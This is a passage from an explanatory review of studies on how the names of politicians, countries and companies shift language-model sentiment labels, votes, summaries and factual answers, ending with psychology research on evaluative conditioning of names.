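| B | −0.90 | −0.52 |
| C | −0.84 | +0.10 |
| D | −0.70 | +1.56 |

The average raw score is −0.85 and the standard deviation is about 0.096. Name D is one and a half standard deviations above average, which looks like strong favouritism even though all four names may still get the label "negative". D's raw score is −0.70, the same score the earlier calculation produced with the probability of "negative" at 0.75. Raw scores of −0.55, −0.25, +0.05 and +0.75 would give the same standardised scores, but A would get "negative" and D would get "positive".

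A standardised score therefore ranks names but does not show how many decisions change. It also gives every template equal weight, so a sentence in which the name shifts the probabilities by a thousandth counts as much as one in which it flips the label. Because each name is compared with the average name, the score cannot show an effect that all names share, such as the drop that all three Spanish party leaders' names caused on posts about corruption.

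### The names, the models and the check against real text

Elbouanani and colleagues tested 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, and 1,200 companies from ten industries. Every list had a sentiment task and three tasks of its own:

- For politicians, the models judged the quality of leadership, the intent behind a policy and the severity of an ethical lapse.
- For countries, they judged credibility, the urgency of a humanitarian situation and the seriousness of a breach of international law.
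- For companies, they judged financial risk, product quality and the severity of a regulatory violation.

The researchers ran 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Cohere. They tested them in English, Russian and Chinese, with four versions of the prompt, and collected about 1.9 billion data points.

Sentences written by a model might give different results from real ones, so the researchers compared the two. They took real sentences from four datasets (news articles, political tweets, financial news and fact-checked statements), replaced the original name with a placeholder, and had GPT-5.1 rewrite details that would not fit other names. Then they generated artificial sentences for the same tasks and checked whether the same names scored high and low on both sets. For Llama-3-70B, the correlations ranged from 0.88 to 0.98. Most of the other models'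 correlations were above 0.8, and the lowest was 0.57, for Cohere's Aya on fact-checked statements in English.

The ranking of names therefore depends little on who wrote the sentences. But a correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a name could still matter more or less in real text than in the artificial sentences.

### Which names gain and which lose

The differences between groups of names were consistent, and most of them were small on the standardised scale.

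| Higher-scoring group | Average | Lower-scoring group | Average | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrist, centre-left and left-wing politicians | 0.040 | Right-wing and far-right politicians | −0.052 | 0.96 |
| Female politicians | 0.075 | Male politicians | −0.019 | 0.99 |
| Western countries | 0.277 | Countries of the Global South | −0.053 | 1.94 |
| Western companies | 0.045 | Companies from the Global South | −0.023 | 0.60 |

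Cohen's d is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of names within the groups. The political gap is large by convention (0.8 or more), which means the two groups are well separated in the ranking. But in a typical sentence, the gap is only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

Individual names stand out more. Donald Trump had the lowest score among politicians, at −0.87, followed by Silvio Berlusconi at −0.63 and Marine Le Pen at −0.52. Jacinda Ardern (+0.55) and Alexei Navalny (+0.50) had the highest. Among countries, Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. Google had the highest score among companies, at +0.82, and Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, had the lowest, at −0.59.

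The political and gender gaps overlap, because women make up 32% of the left-wing politicians on the list and 12% of the far-right ones. There is separate evidence that both politics and gender matter. An earlier study, *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, replaced 1,319 real politicians with invented people of the same gender, birth year and country. The political differences largely disappeared, so they came from what the models had learned about the real politicians. But invented women still scored slightly higher than invented men, and Russian and other non-Western names scored lower than Western ones.

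A model's judgement of an obscure politician may depend more on the name than on the person. When Elbouanani and colleagues compared politicians by the full pattern of labels each received, the most similar pairs tended to share a first name, such as Piotr Zgorzelski and Piotr Grzymowicz. The models probably had little information about either man and relied on associations with "Piotr". The same could happen to private individuals, whom the study did not include.

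Which groups models favour often depends on the task. Far-right politicians scored −0.131 when models judged the intent behind a policy, where the less favourable labels are "populism" and "lobbying", but they scored slightly above everyone else on leadership. European companies did well on product quality, but models judged their regulatory violations more severely. African companies showed the reverse pattern. The researchers suggest that models associate prominent companies with both good products and legal trouble because the press reports on both.

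Israel shows the clearest reversal. Its score averaged +0.149 on three of the tasks and −0.427 on breaches of international law. Averaging all four tasks gives about 0.005, which would make the models look neutral about Israel. The legal task's two labels are "ordinary breach" and "serious violation", so the models were more likely to call the same breach serious when Israel committed it. The United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom also scored low on this task, while Ukraine and Taiwan scored high. Elbouanani and colleagues think that models associate military activity and prominence with breaking the law, which would explain why the pattern does not follow the usual divide between Western and other countries.

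A country can score low without being disfavoured. In the humanitarian task, which produced the sharpest contrast between rich and poor countries, models rate how urgent a situation is, and "critical" has the lowest weight. If a model rates the same blocked aid delivery as more urgent in the Gaza Strip than in Denmark, Gaza's score falls, although an aid agency using the model might send Gaza more help. The score mixes a country's circumstances with the attitude toward it, much as the valence scores for the Rohingya did. This mixing probably explains part of the gap between Western countries and the Global South.

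The language affected the size of the scores more than their direction. Scores were more than twice as large in English as in Russian or Chinese. Chinese and Russian names each scored lower in their own language than in English. By contrast, DeepSeek's direct ratings were more favourable to China in Chinese, but the models and tasks differ too much for a firm comparison. Larger models had larger scores, and post-trained models had smaller scores than base models.

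### How many labels change?

In an appendix to the study, Elbouanani and colleagues report F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, which gives the best indication of how many decisions a name affects. For most names, F1 stayed close to the average, and no name improved it by more than 0.009. The largest average drop was 0.10, for North Korea, whose F1 in the credibility task was 0.16 below average. Navalny's F1 was 0.03 below average even though his name attracted favourable labels, because a label that is too favourable is also wrong.

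The researchers also replaced every name with the letter X, which had no significant effect on accuracy. This suggests that most names barely lower accuracy in these tasks and that a few lower it a lot. It does not prove that labels rarely change, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an accuracy score.

The 2025 study measured changes in labels more directly. Its researchers put the politicians' names into 450 sentences from European newspapers and calculated the entropy of the labels that each sentence received. Entropy is zero when all the names get the same label and rises as the labels become more mixed. Averaging it over the sentences gives an inconsistency score:

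IC = (1/m) × Σ H(Yᵢ)

Here *m* is the number of sentences and H(Yᵢ) is the entropy of the labels for sentence *i*. All 42 combinations of model and language scored above zero, so names changed the labels and not only the probabilities. Invented names made the labels more consistent and slightly more accurate in most cases. That differs from the result with X in 2026, perhaps because newspaper sentences express opinions less directly than the artificial templates, so a name can influence the label more.

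That raises a doubt about the 2026 test as well, because its sentences may not always settle the answer. The models' average F1 was 0.87 for countries' credibility, which has two labels, but 0.47 for politicians' leadership, which has four, and 0.38 for companies' regulatory violations, which has six. In the harder tasks, models often missed the intended label whatever the name was. They may be bad at these tasks, but some sentences may also leave open whether, say, a leader's performance was "bad" or "catastrophic". A name can then affect the label without contradicting the text. The credibility task, where the drop for North Korea is large, is better evidence that a name can override a text.

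Elbouanani and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT and Gemini because running them at this scale would have cost too much. The newest model they tested dates from April 2025, so the results may not describe current leading models. They tested the models only on labelling single sentences. A model that labels a sentence correctly could still write about the same country with a slant, and the effect of a name might be weaker or stronger in a long document.

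### The same motion from a different party

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* uses a score that counts decisions. Its researchers collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They removed each motion's persuasive introduction and kept only the proposed action. Each model voted on every motion first with no party named, and then again with each party in that parliament named in turn.

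The Entity Bias Index for a party *x* is the average change in the model's vote:

EBI(x) = (1/n) × Σ [R(x, i) − R(−, i)] × 100%

R is 1 for a vote in favour and 0 for a vote against, *n* is the number of motions, and the dash means that no party is named. Suppose a model supports 600 of 1,000 motions when no party is named and 560 of them when they come from party *x*. The index is then −4%, because the model cast 40 fewer votes in favour. The index is a net figure, so it would also be −4% if the model stopped supporting 100 motions and started supporting 60 others.

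Right-wing parties lost the most support, among them the VVD, SGP, PVV and FvD in the Netherlands, the Conservatives and the Progress Party in Norway, and the PP and Vox in Spain. The effect was especially clear in GPT-4o mini, whose support for right-wing parties fell in all three countries. Increases in support were less closely related to parties' politics. A few models became somewhat more supportive of Dutch left-wing and centre-left parties, but Llama 2 also favoured the BBB, a Dutch farmers' party, and became more supportive of motions from every Spanish party.

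The researchers did not test why the losses were stronger than the gains, but their other results suggest a reason. With no party named, the models already voted most like left-wing and centre-left parties. Naming a left-wing party may therefore add little support for a motion the model would back anyway, while naming a right-wing party adds a reason to vote against it. Also, when a model already supports most motions, its support can fall further than it can rise.

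Part of the change may come from the altered wording of the prompt, whichever party is named. The smaller models sometimes changed their votes when the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. This could explain why Llama 2 became more favourable to every Spanish party and Mistral-7B less favourable to nearly every Norwegian one. It is a less likely explanation for GPT-4o mini, whose votes rarely changed with rewording. Comparing parties with one another, instead of with the unnamed version, mostly avoids the problem, and the right-wing parties still fare worse.

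These shifts are not errors in the way a wrong credibility label is, because a motion's text does not settle whether someone should vote for it, and human legislators often consider who proposed it. A call to review asylum procedures may mean something different coming from the PVV, which wants to restrict immigration, than from a green party. The index measures how much a party's name affects a model's judgement, but does not show whether the name is legitimate evidence.

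### Company names in financial news

Investors use language models to judge whether news is good or bad for a company, so finance researchers have studied the effect of names in some detail. In *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024) asked seven models to rate passages from Japanese earnings reports from 1 (bad) to 5 (good). Each model rated every passage twice, once with the company's name in the prompt and once without it. The table gives the results for six of the models and leaves out Qwen2-7B, which often failed to give a valid rating.

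| Model | Rating rose with the name | Rating stayed the same | Rating fell with the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 82% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 67% | 17% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 84% | 9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7% | 88% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 87% | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3% | 81% | 16% |

Nakagawa and colleagues summarise this as a change in about 10–20% of cases, but their counts for GPT-3.5 come to about a third. Nearly all the changes were by a single point. The better models tended to change less, while Elbouanani and colleagues found that larger models have stronger biases toward politicians and countries. Both findings can be true, because Elbouanani and colleagues measured standardised scores, which can grow even when fewer labels change.

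The passages can mention the company, as an example about Nissan does, so the version without a name may still have revealed it, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. But the researchers did not test an invented company name, so some ratings may have changed only because the prompt was worded differently.

It is also unclear which companies benefit. With GPT-3.5, companies whose ratings rose were slightly smaller on average than those whose ratings fell, but with Claude 3 Haiku they were larger. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites work in which models favoured large companies and American-trained models made overly optimistic forecasts about Chinese ones. The optimism about Chinese companies does not fit well with the general preference for Western companies in the larger test, so the direction of the effect probably depends on the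 task.

### What hiding the company's name did

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, tested whether a company's name makes a model's reading of a headline worse. They used GPT-3.5 and more than 300,000 headlines, replacing the company's name and the names of its best-known products with "Blahblahblah". They simulated buying shares after good news and betting against them after bad news, and compared the profits with and without names.

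The researchers expected the company names to help GPT-3.5 with headlines from before September 2021, when its training data ended, because that data might have included what happened to the company next. The table shows the average daily return in basis points (hundredths of a percent), before trading costs.

| Headlines | Period | With names | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies of all sizes | 2015 to September 2021 | 25.08 | 30.97 |
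| Large companies (S&P 500) | 2015 to September 2021 | 10.74 | 13.84 |
| Companies of all sizes | October 2021 to 2022 | 16.32 | 11.09 |
| Large companies (S&P 500) | October 2021 to 2022 | 6.07 | 12.23 |

In the earlier period, hiding the names raised returns on both sets of headlines. Glasserman and Lin conclude that GPT-3.5's general knowledge of a company interfered with its reading of the headline, and that this hurt returns more than any knowledge of the future helped them. They call this the distraction effect. For example, GPT-3.5 judged a headline announcing that Pfizer would buy Allergan to be bad news for Allergan when the name was shown, but good news when it was hidden. Allergan's shares rose at first, but the deal collapsed months later, and the model may have learned of the collapse in training.

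The evidence is weaker than the average returns suggest. Only the difference for large companies in the earlier period is statistically clear. In the later period, which is closer to how an investor would use the model, hiding the names helped with large companies and seemed to hurt in the broader set, but neither result is conclusive. Profit is also an indirect measure of how well a model reads a text. In the broader set, hiding the names in the earlier period raised the share of wrong calls from 17.6% to 39.0%. Hiding the names still earned more because the mistakes GPT-3.5 made only when it saw the name were much more expensive.

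Later studies also found that the effect depends on the kind of news. In *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (2026), hiding organisations' names improved predictions for three of four types of event but made them worse for mergers and acquisitions. Where predictions improved, the researchers believe the classifiers had learned facts about particular companies that did not carry over to new data. *Transformer-based CoVaR* (2026) used news about eight banks to estimate how trouble at one bank could spread through the financial system. Hiding the banks' names changed the estimates by roughly 12–14%, but they still showed that risk rises during crises.

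The strongest evidence against hiding names comes from *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4o mini read transcripts of calls between companies and investors and estimate the chance that the company's credit rating would fall within a year. All 2,488 transcripts in the main test were from after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the results. When the model read the original text, a one-standard-deviation rise in its estimate went with a 6.1-percentage-point higher chance of a downgrade. With anonymised text, the figure was 4.7 or 4.9 points, depending on the method. The estimate from anonymised text added no detectable information to the estimate from the original. The researchers found a similar loss when they used news headlines to predict share returns.

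Wu and colleagues explain this with the example of a company that plans to lay off 10,000 people. The layoffs may be a sign of deeper trouble at a struggling retailer, but of cost control at a profitable technology company. The two announcements can become identical once they are anonymised.

This conflicts less with the distraction effect than it seems to. The anonymised transcripts had lost numbers, dates and places as well as names, so the missing names explain only part of the damage. When the researchers restored one kind of information at a time, names of people and organisations helped more than places, as did numbers. The task also matters. Knowing a company's identity can improve a forecast of its credit rating, but it should matter much less when judging whether a sentence describes good or bad results.

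Removing a name also doesn't always stop a model from identifying whom a text is about. GPT-4o mini could still name the company in 67% of the transcripts that Wu and colleagues anonymised with standard software. When a language model also rewrote recognisable passages, this fell to 9%. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, found the same problem in news about S&P 500 companies after removing names, people, dates and price changes. Three commercial models picked the right company from four in the same industry in 62–74% of cases, compared with a baseline of 28%. Comparing real news with and without names can therefore understate how much a company's identity affects a model's answers. Generic sentences written for a name-substitution test largely avoid this problem, because little else in them identifies anyone.

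## Do summaries and factual answers shift with the name?

Writing a summary or an answer involves many more choices than labelling a sentence, so a name has more ways to affect the result. Suppose a minister promised to publish a report before a vote, published it a week late and apologised. A model's account could become unfair to the minister by three routes:

- **A false statement:** the model writes that the minister never published the report.
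- **Selective facts:** the model mentions the missed deadline and leaves out the apology.
- **Loaded wording:** the model includes every fact but writes that the minister "finally coughed up" the report.

Researchers can find false statements in a summary by comparing it with its source, and loaded wording by target-directed scoring. The choice of which facts to include is harder to judge, because every summary leaves something out and someone has to decide which facts mattered. Swapping the names in an article helps, because the model has the same facts to choose from in both versions.

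### One article with two presidents' names

Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, ran this test on news articles from 2020 and 2021. They used 157,648 articles that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. In each article they replaced the name with the other man's, or with Barack Obama's or George W. Bush's, and had four models summarise both versions. PreSumm copies sentences from the article, while PEGASUS, BART and ProphetNet write their own. All four models date from 2019 or 2020 and are far weaker than current chatbots, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

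The three models that write their own summaries named Trump less often than they named the other presidents in the same article. They also used the word "administration" less often with Trump's name, which made government decisions look more like his own. With Biden's name, "vice president" appeared more often in nearly all cases, even in articles from 2021, when he was president. This is probably because these models learned to summarise from news published between 2007 and 2015, and Biden was vice president for most of that time.

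Swapping a politician's name changed a summary most when the politician was central to the article. When Biden's name replaced Trump's, summaries of articles about impeachment changed a lot, while those of articles about the coronavirus or the police changed little.

Counting names and titles can detect selection and, in the case of "vice president", possible false statements, but not loaded wording. Zhou and Tan warn against reading their results as evidence that the models were anti-Trump. They report how statistically reliable the differences are but say little about their size, and with this many articles a tiny difference can be reliable. Swapping the names but not the titles also created some odd texts. A 2020 article could refer to "President Joe Biden", and a model might have "corrected" the title based on its training.

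### Summaries of several articles

*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested newer models on a harder task, combining several articles about one event. Each set included articles from outlets that the media-rating company AllSides places on the left, in the centre and on the right. The 13 models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

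One of their five measures, entity sentiment similarity, tests whether a summary keeps its sources' attitude toward the entities in it. For each event, the researchers took the two entities that appeared most often in both the articles and the summary. A classifier labelled the text about each entity as positive, neutral or negative. They then calculated the Wasserstein distance between the articles' labels and the summary's labels, which is the share of labels that would have to move to make the two sets match, multiplied by how far they would move.

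Suppose the articles' sentences about a senator are 40% negative, 40% neutral and 20% positive, and the summary's sentences are 20% negative, 60% neutral and 20% positive. Moving 20% of the articles' labels one step, from negative to neutral, makes the two distributions match. If each step counts as 1, the distance is 0.2.

This measure can detect loaded wording and cases where a model drops hostile sentences about someone, but not false statements. It also takes the sources as the standard, so a summary that faithfully repeats unfair coverage gets a perfect score. Because the researchers didn't swap any names, a poor score doesn't prove that the name was the cause.

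Mid-sized models were fairer overall than the largest ones. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 billion and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion had the best balance across all five measures. The Llama family did best on entity sentiment.

Huang and colleagues then tried four prompts meant to reduce bias:

- an instruction to summarise fairly
- a "fair summariser" persona
- step-by-step guidelines for covering several viewpoints
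- information about each publisher's political leaning, with instructions that included preserving the sources' sentiment toward each entity

The prompts asking for fairness clearly changed the measures of overall tone and political balance, for better or worse depending on the model. They barely changed entity sentiment, and having the largest model in each family pick the fairest of several summaries didn't improve it either. The prompts also made selection worse in one respect, because summaries in all three families mentioned fewer of the people and organisations in the articles.

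Huang and colleagues suspect that models store sentiment toward an entity as directions in their activations, which prompts can't easily change. They did not test this, and it doesn't fit well with the large shifts in valence that different prompts produced in VIBE. A simpler explanation is that a general request for fairness doesn't specify which entity the model is portraying differently from the sources, or whether the portrayal should be more positive or more negative. The measure may also be too noisy to detect small improvements, since the classifier makes mistakes and a summary may contain only a few sentences about each entity.

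*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) looks more directly at selection. It compares summaries of European Parliament debates with the individual speeches, allowing for when each speech came in the debate. When Microsoft's Phi-4 summarised debates in stages, its summaries represented speeches by left-of-centre parties better. The party could be the cause, but the speeches also differed in content, and some may have been easier to summarise.

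### Rival accounts of the same history

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, tested how four models respond to countries' conflicting accounts of their shared history. They collected 109 events from conflicts between the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the Soviet Union, such as the First Opium War and the Korean War. Each event had a neutral description and two statements, each giving one country's view. The models had to decide whether the first statement was correct, the second was correct, both were equally correct, or both were incorrect or misleading.

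The researchers ran the test with no labels on the statements, with labels naming the right country, and with the two labels swapped. The table shows the results for the 14 events involving the United States and China. Each model judged every event three times, so each percentage is out of only 42 answers.

| Model | Chose the US view, no labels | Chose the Chinese view, no labels | Rejected both, no labels | Rejected both, correct labels | Rejected both, swapped labels |
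|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 81% | 19% | 0% | 7% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31% | 21% | 10% | 0% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29% | 24% | 5% | 26% | 76% |
| GigaChat-Max | 71% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 14% |

Without labels, GPT-4o mini and Russia's GigaChat-Max usually chose the American view, while the other two models most often called the views equally correct. Adding the correct labels changed many answers, but not in a consistent direction. With labels, GigaChat-Max chose the American view 14% of the time, down from 71%, and mostly called the two views equally correct. In disputes between the United Kingdom and the United States, labels raised GPT-4o mini's share of answers choosing the American view from 76% to 91%, but raised Qwen's share of "equally correct" answers from 9% to 73%.

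With the country labels swapped, three of the four models often rejected both statements. A model that used only the text would have answered as before, and one that used only the country's name would have changed sides. Salnikov and colleagues suggest that the models may have been confused, but rejecting both statements can also be correct. For example, a defence of American sanctions on China is misleading when labelled as China's position. The test therefore can't show whether a model favours a country or has noticed that the labels are wrong. Name-substitution tests avoid this problem when they use sentences that would fit any country.

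The preference for the American view is also weak evidence of bias, because the researchers had no independent measure of which view was more accurate. They used language models to draft some of the statements and then edited them, so one side's statements may have been more convincing. The models only chose between ready-made accounts, so the test can't detect any of the three routes in text that a model writes itself.

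Asking the models to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes had little effect. GPT-4o mini's support for the American view over the Chinese one rose from 81% to 83%. But when the researchers told the models to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four chose the Chinese view at least 92% of the time.

### The same politician in two encyclopedias

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written entirely by its model Grok and promoted as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who served in government between 2016 and 2023. Each comparison keeps the name the same and changes the writer.

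Four models rated each article on a scale from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). Their instructions defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's policy does. The table shows how often each model rated an article neutral.

| Judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 70% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 87% |
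| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 90% |
| Average | 61% | 70% |

Every judge model, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia. But Claude found bias in three-quarters of all articles and DeepSeek in about one in eight, so the averages depend heavily on which judges the researchers chose. The researchers also took their definition of neutrality from Wikipedia, which could have favored Wikipedia. To check this, they removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles, and 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same.

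The researchers also used experts' ratings of each politician's party on nine dimensions, such as economic policy and LGBT equality, to test which politicians each encyclopedia described more favourably. Both described politicians favourably overall. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians from parties further to the economic right, with ratings rising by 0.22 points for each standard deviation. Economic position had no clear effect in Wikipedia. Support for LGBT equality raised the Wikipedia rating by 0.08 points and lowered the Grokipedia rating by about 0.10.

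The comparison between the two encyclopedias is more trustworthy than either one's absolute rating. If a judge reacts to a politician's name the same way in both articles, subtracting one rating from the other removes the effect, but it remains in the absolute ratings. Those ratings matter for tests that treat Wikipedia as a neutral reference, as *Dialect vs Demographics* does, because the judges rated these Wikipedia articles non-neutral about 30% of the time.

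The judges considered whether an article covered viewpoints in proportion and whether it used judgemental language, so their ratings combine the two. They did not check the facts against other sources, so they could miss a false statement in neutral language. Vlahos and colleagues also did not have human readers rate the articles for comparison.

### Changing the user instead of the politician

A model's account of a politician may also depend on who asks. Princeton University researchers tested this in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), which reports preliminary results. Just before the November 2026 midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races sent political questions from their own accounts. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote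 for.

Each user sent every question twice with ChatGPT's memory on, so that it could draw on their earlier conversations, and twice with memory off. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which answers used memory. ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing changes, so the researchers subtracted that ordinary variation:

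memory effect = average gap between answers with different settings − average gap between answers with the same setting

The effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Turning memory on also moved answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. These shifts are small, but individual answers could change more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off and one rated −3 with memory on, which recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of the 576 voting-advice answers recommended a candidate outright, both with memory on.

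The slant seemed to come mainly from what the answers emphasised (the selective route). The researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources, although there were small differences in form. Tameez (2026) reported for Nieman Lab that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The finding about emphasis is based partly on ruling out other explanations, and the published results don't cover factual errors. Princeton's CITP Blog (2026) republished the results on 18 November with the same figures and the same warning that they may change.

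This audit varied the users and kept the candidates the same, so it doesn't measure the effect of a politician's name. It does show that the usual tests, which query a model without any user history, may miss part of the slant that people see in practice.

### Does accuracy itself depend on the name?

Few studies directly test whether models make more factual errors about some named people than about others. To test this well, researchers would ask a model the same kinds of questions about equally famous people, such as which offices they held or how they voted, and record whether each error made the person look better or worse. The closest work on politics is about parties rather than individuals.

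*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) tested three models with questions that assumed a false claim about a German party. One asked whether voters had discovered that the centre-right CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a national currency, which it did not want to do. GPT-4o corrected the false claim in 38% of its answers, accepted it in 41% and was unclear in the rest.

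GPT-4o corrected false claims about the AfD, a far-right party, more readily than false claims about other parties. When it could reliably state a party's real position if asked directly, it corrected 57% of false claims about the AfD, 52% about Die Linke, a left-wing party, and fewer about the two parties nearer the centre. It also tended to correct claims about the AfD when its direct answers were less reliable. In this respect it treated the AfD more favourably than the other parties, although several studies find that models treat right-wing parties less favourably. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may have learned this from human conversations, in which people challenge claims about controversial parties more often. The parties also hold different positions, so the questions may not have been equally difficult.

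*Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the evidence the same and changing the party's name. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash received passages about party positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections, with either the party's real name or a label such as "Party A". Other models then checked each answer for invented claims, missing content, and added or softened rhetoric. Because these checks are separate, the test can distinguish the three ways a name might change an answer.

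In the German results, the models scored 97% on average when the evidence was clear. Their scores stayed within one percentage point of that even when a passage attributed a distant opponent's position to a party, so what they had learned about a party rarely overrode a clear text. Scores fell to 80–86% when the evidence was missing, vague or contradictory. Peters and colleagues report that the failures varied with the party's name, which suggests that the models filled gaps with what they already associated with the party. The models also toned down strong political language even when the evidence was clear.

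In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) found something similar when four small or older models answered questions about 21,727 American news articles, using only the article in question. The article did not support between 8% and 21% of the sentences in their answers, and this rate differed little between left-leaning and right-leaning sources. But a classifier labelled 67.5% of the unsupported sentences as left-leaning, and even in answers about right-leaning articles the share was 63.2%. In the three models whose certainty the researchers could measure, unsupported sentences tended to appear when the model was less certain which word to write next, as would happen if it were guessing.

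This study can detect false or unsupported statements, but it tests their political slant, not the effect of a name. The size of the slant is also uncertain because Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on whole articles and compared its results with an even split. If the classifier tends to label short, neutral sentences as left-leaning, it accounts for some of the apparent slant.

Two studies examine accuracy about individuals, but neither measures valence. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models who had said or written certain quotations. The main set had 7,964 quotations from 2,968 people, divided equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and matched for fame by the number of Google results for their names. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right person about a quarter of the time. All the models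 were more accurate for white authors, particularly white men.

Berman and colleagues also tested for omissions by asking models for the context of a quotation without asking who wrote it. Models left out white authors less often than other authors, and they omitted names even when the prompt included them. GPT-5.1, for example, could identify the novelist Alice Walker when asked directly, but left her out when describing the context of her words. The test can therefore detect omissions as well as false statements. Matching authors for fame rules out fame as an explanation for the differences, but some quotations may still be better known than others by equally famous people.

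*NameBERT* (2026) analyses GPT-4o's answers to 1,041 factual questions whose correct answer was a person's name. Accuracy varied with the ethnic origin of the name, and English names, the largest group, did not have the highest accuracy. When GPT-4o gave a wrong name, it showed no strong tendency to replace names from one group with names from another. The questions differed between groups, so some groups may have had harder ones.

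## Can a name pick up its valence from the words around it?

A model might treat a name negatively just because unpleasant words often appeared near it in the training text. Psychologists have long studied a similar effect in people, called evaluative conditioning. In experiments around 1940, people rated political slogans differently after reading them over a free lunch or in a room with a bad smell.

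### Dutch and Swedish, Tom and Bill

Staats and Staats (1958), in *Attitudes Established by Classical Conditioning*, tested whether names pick up valence from words paired with them. They told psychology students that the experiment was about learning two lists of words at once. One list, shown on a screen, was German, Swedish, Italian, French, Dutch and Greek. About a second after each name appeared, the experimenter said a word aloud and the students repeated it.

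Each name appeared 18 times, with a different spoken word each time. For half of the students, Dutch always came with pleasant words, such as "gift" and "happy", and Swedish with unpleasant ones, such as "bitter" and "failure". The other half heard the reverse. The remaining names came with words like "chair" and "twelve". A second experiment followed the same procedure with men's names, pairing Tom and Bill with the pleasant and unpleasant words.

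The students then rated each name from 1 (pleasant) to 7 (unpleasant). Staats and Staats excluded 17 students who had noticed the pattern and dropped four more at random to keep the groups equal, which left 24 in the first experiment and 48 in the second.

| Name | Average rating after pleasant words | Average rating after unpleasant words |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Swedish | 1.83 | 3.42 |
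| Tom | 2.71 | 3.42 |
| Bill | 1.79 | 4.12 |

On average, unpleasant words made a name's rating worse by 0.8 points in the first experiment and 1.5 points in the second. Among the nationalities, Dutch was an exception and got the same rating with pleasant words as with unpleasant ones. One group of students also gave more pleasant ratings overall, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Staats and Staats thought that the same thing happens in ordinary language. They drew on the psychologist O. H. Mowrer, who had suggested that a sentence is a conditioning device. On this view, hearing "Dutch people are honest" attaches the good feeling of "honest" to "Dutch", and someone who hears many such sentences develops a very positive attitude toward the Dutch.

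Page (1969), in *Social Psychology of a Classical Conditioning of Attitudes Experiment*, argued that the students were mostly giving the experimenter the ratings they thought he wanted. In an earlier study, a woman who had rated the name Bill as unpleasant told Page, "I don't really dislike the name Bill, that's my husband's name". For the 1969 study, Page repeated the procedure with 288 students and nonsense syllables such as "yof" and "wuh", and questioned the students closely afterwards. Their ratings depended more on whether they had guessed the purpose of the ratings than on whether they had noticed the pairings. The effect was stronger among students well into a psychology course, and weaker when extra syllables made the pattern harder to spot.

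Later experiments suggest a real but modest effect. Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, combined 214 studies and found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations. About 70% of the variation between studies reflected real differences between them rather than chance.

The effect seems to be smaller when researchers use conditioning to change attitudes or behaviour in practice. *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025) combines 505 results from 23,845 participants and reports an average effect of 0.21, but there is some sign that studies finding no effect are missing from the literature. The effect was also smaller when researchers waited before measuring it. The valence of a familiar name may be harder to change than that of a new one, although the two reviews cover studies that differ in other ways. How much conditioning matters in everyday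 life is still an open question, according to the review *Evaluative Conditioning* (2023).

### Automatic association or a belief?

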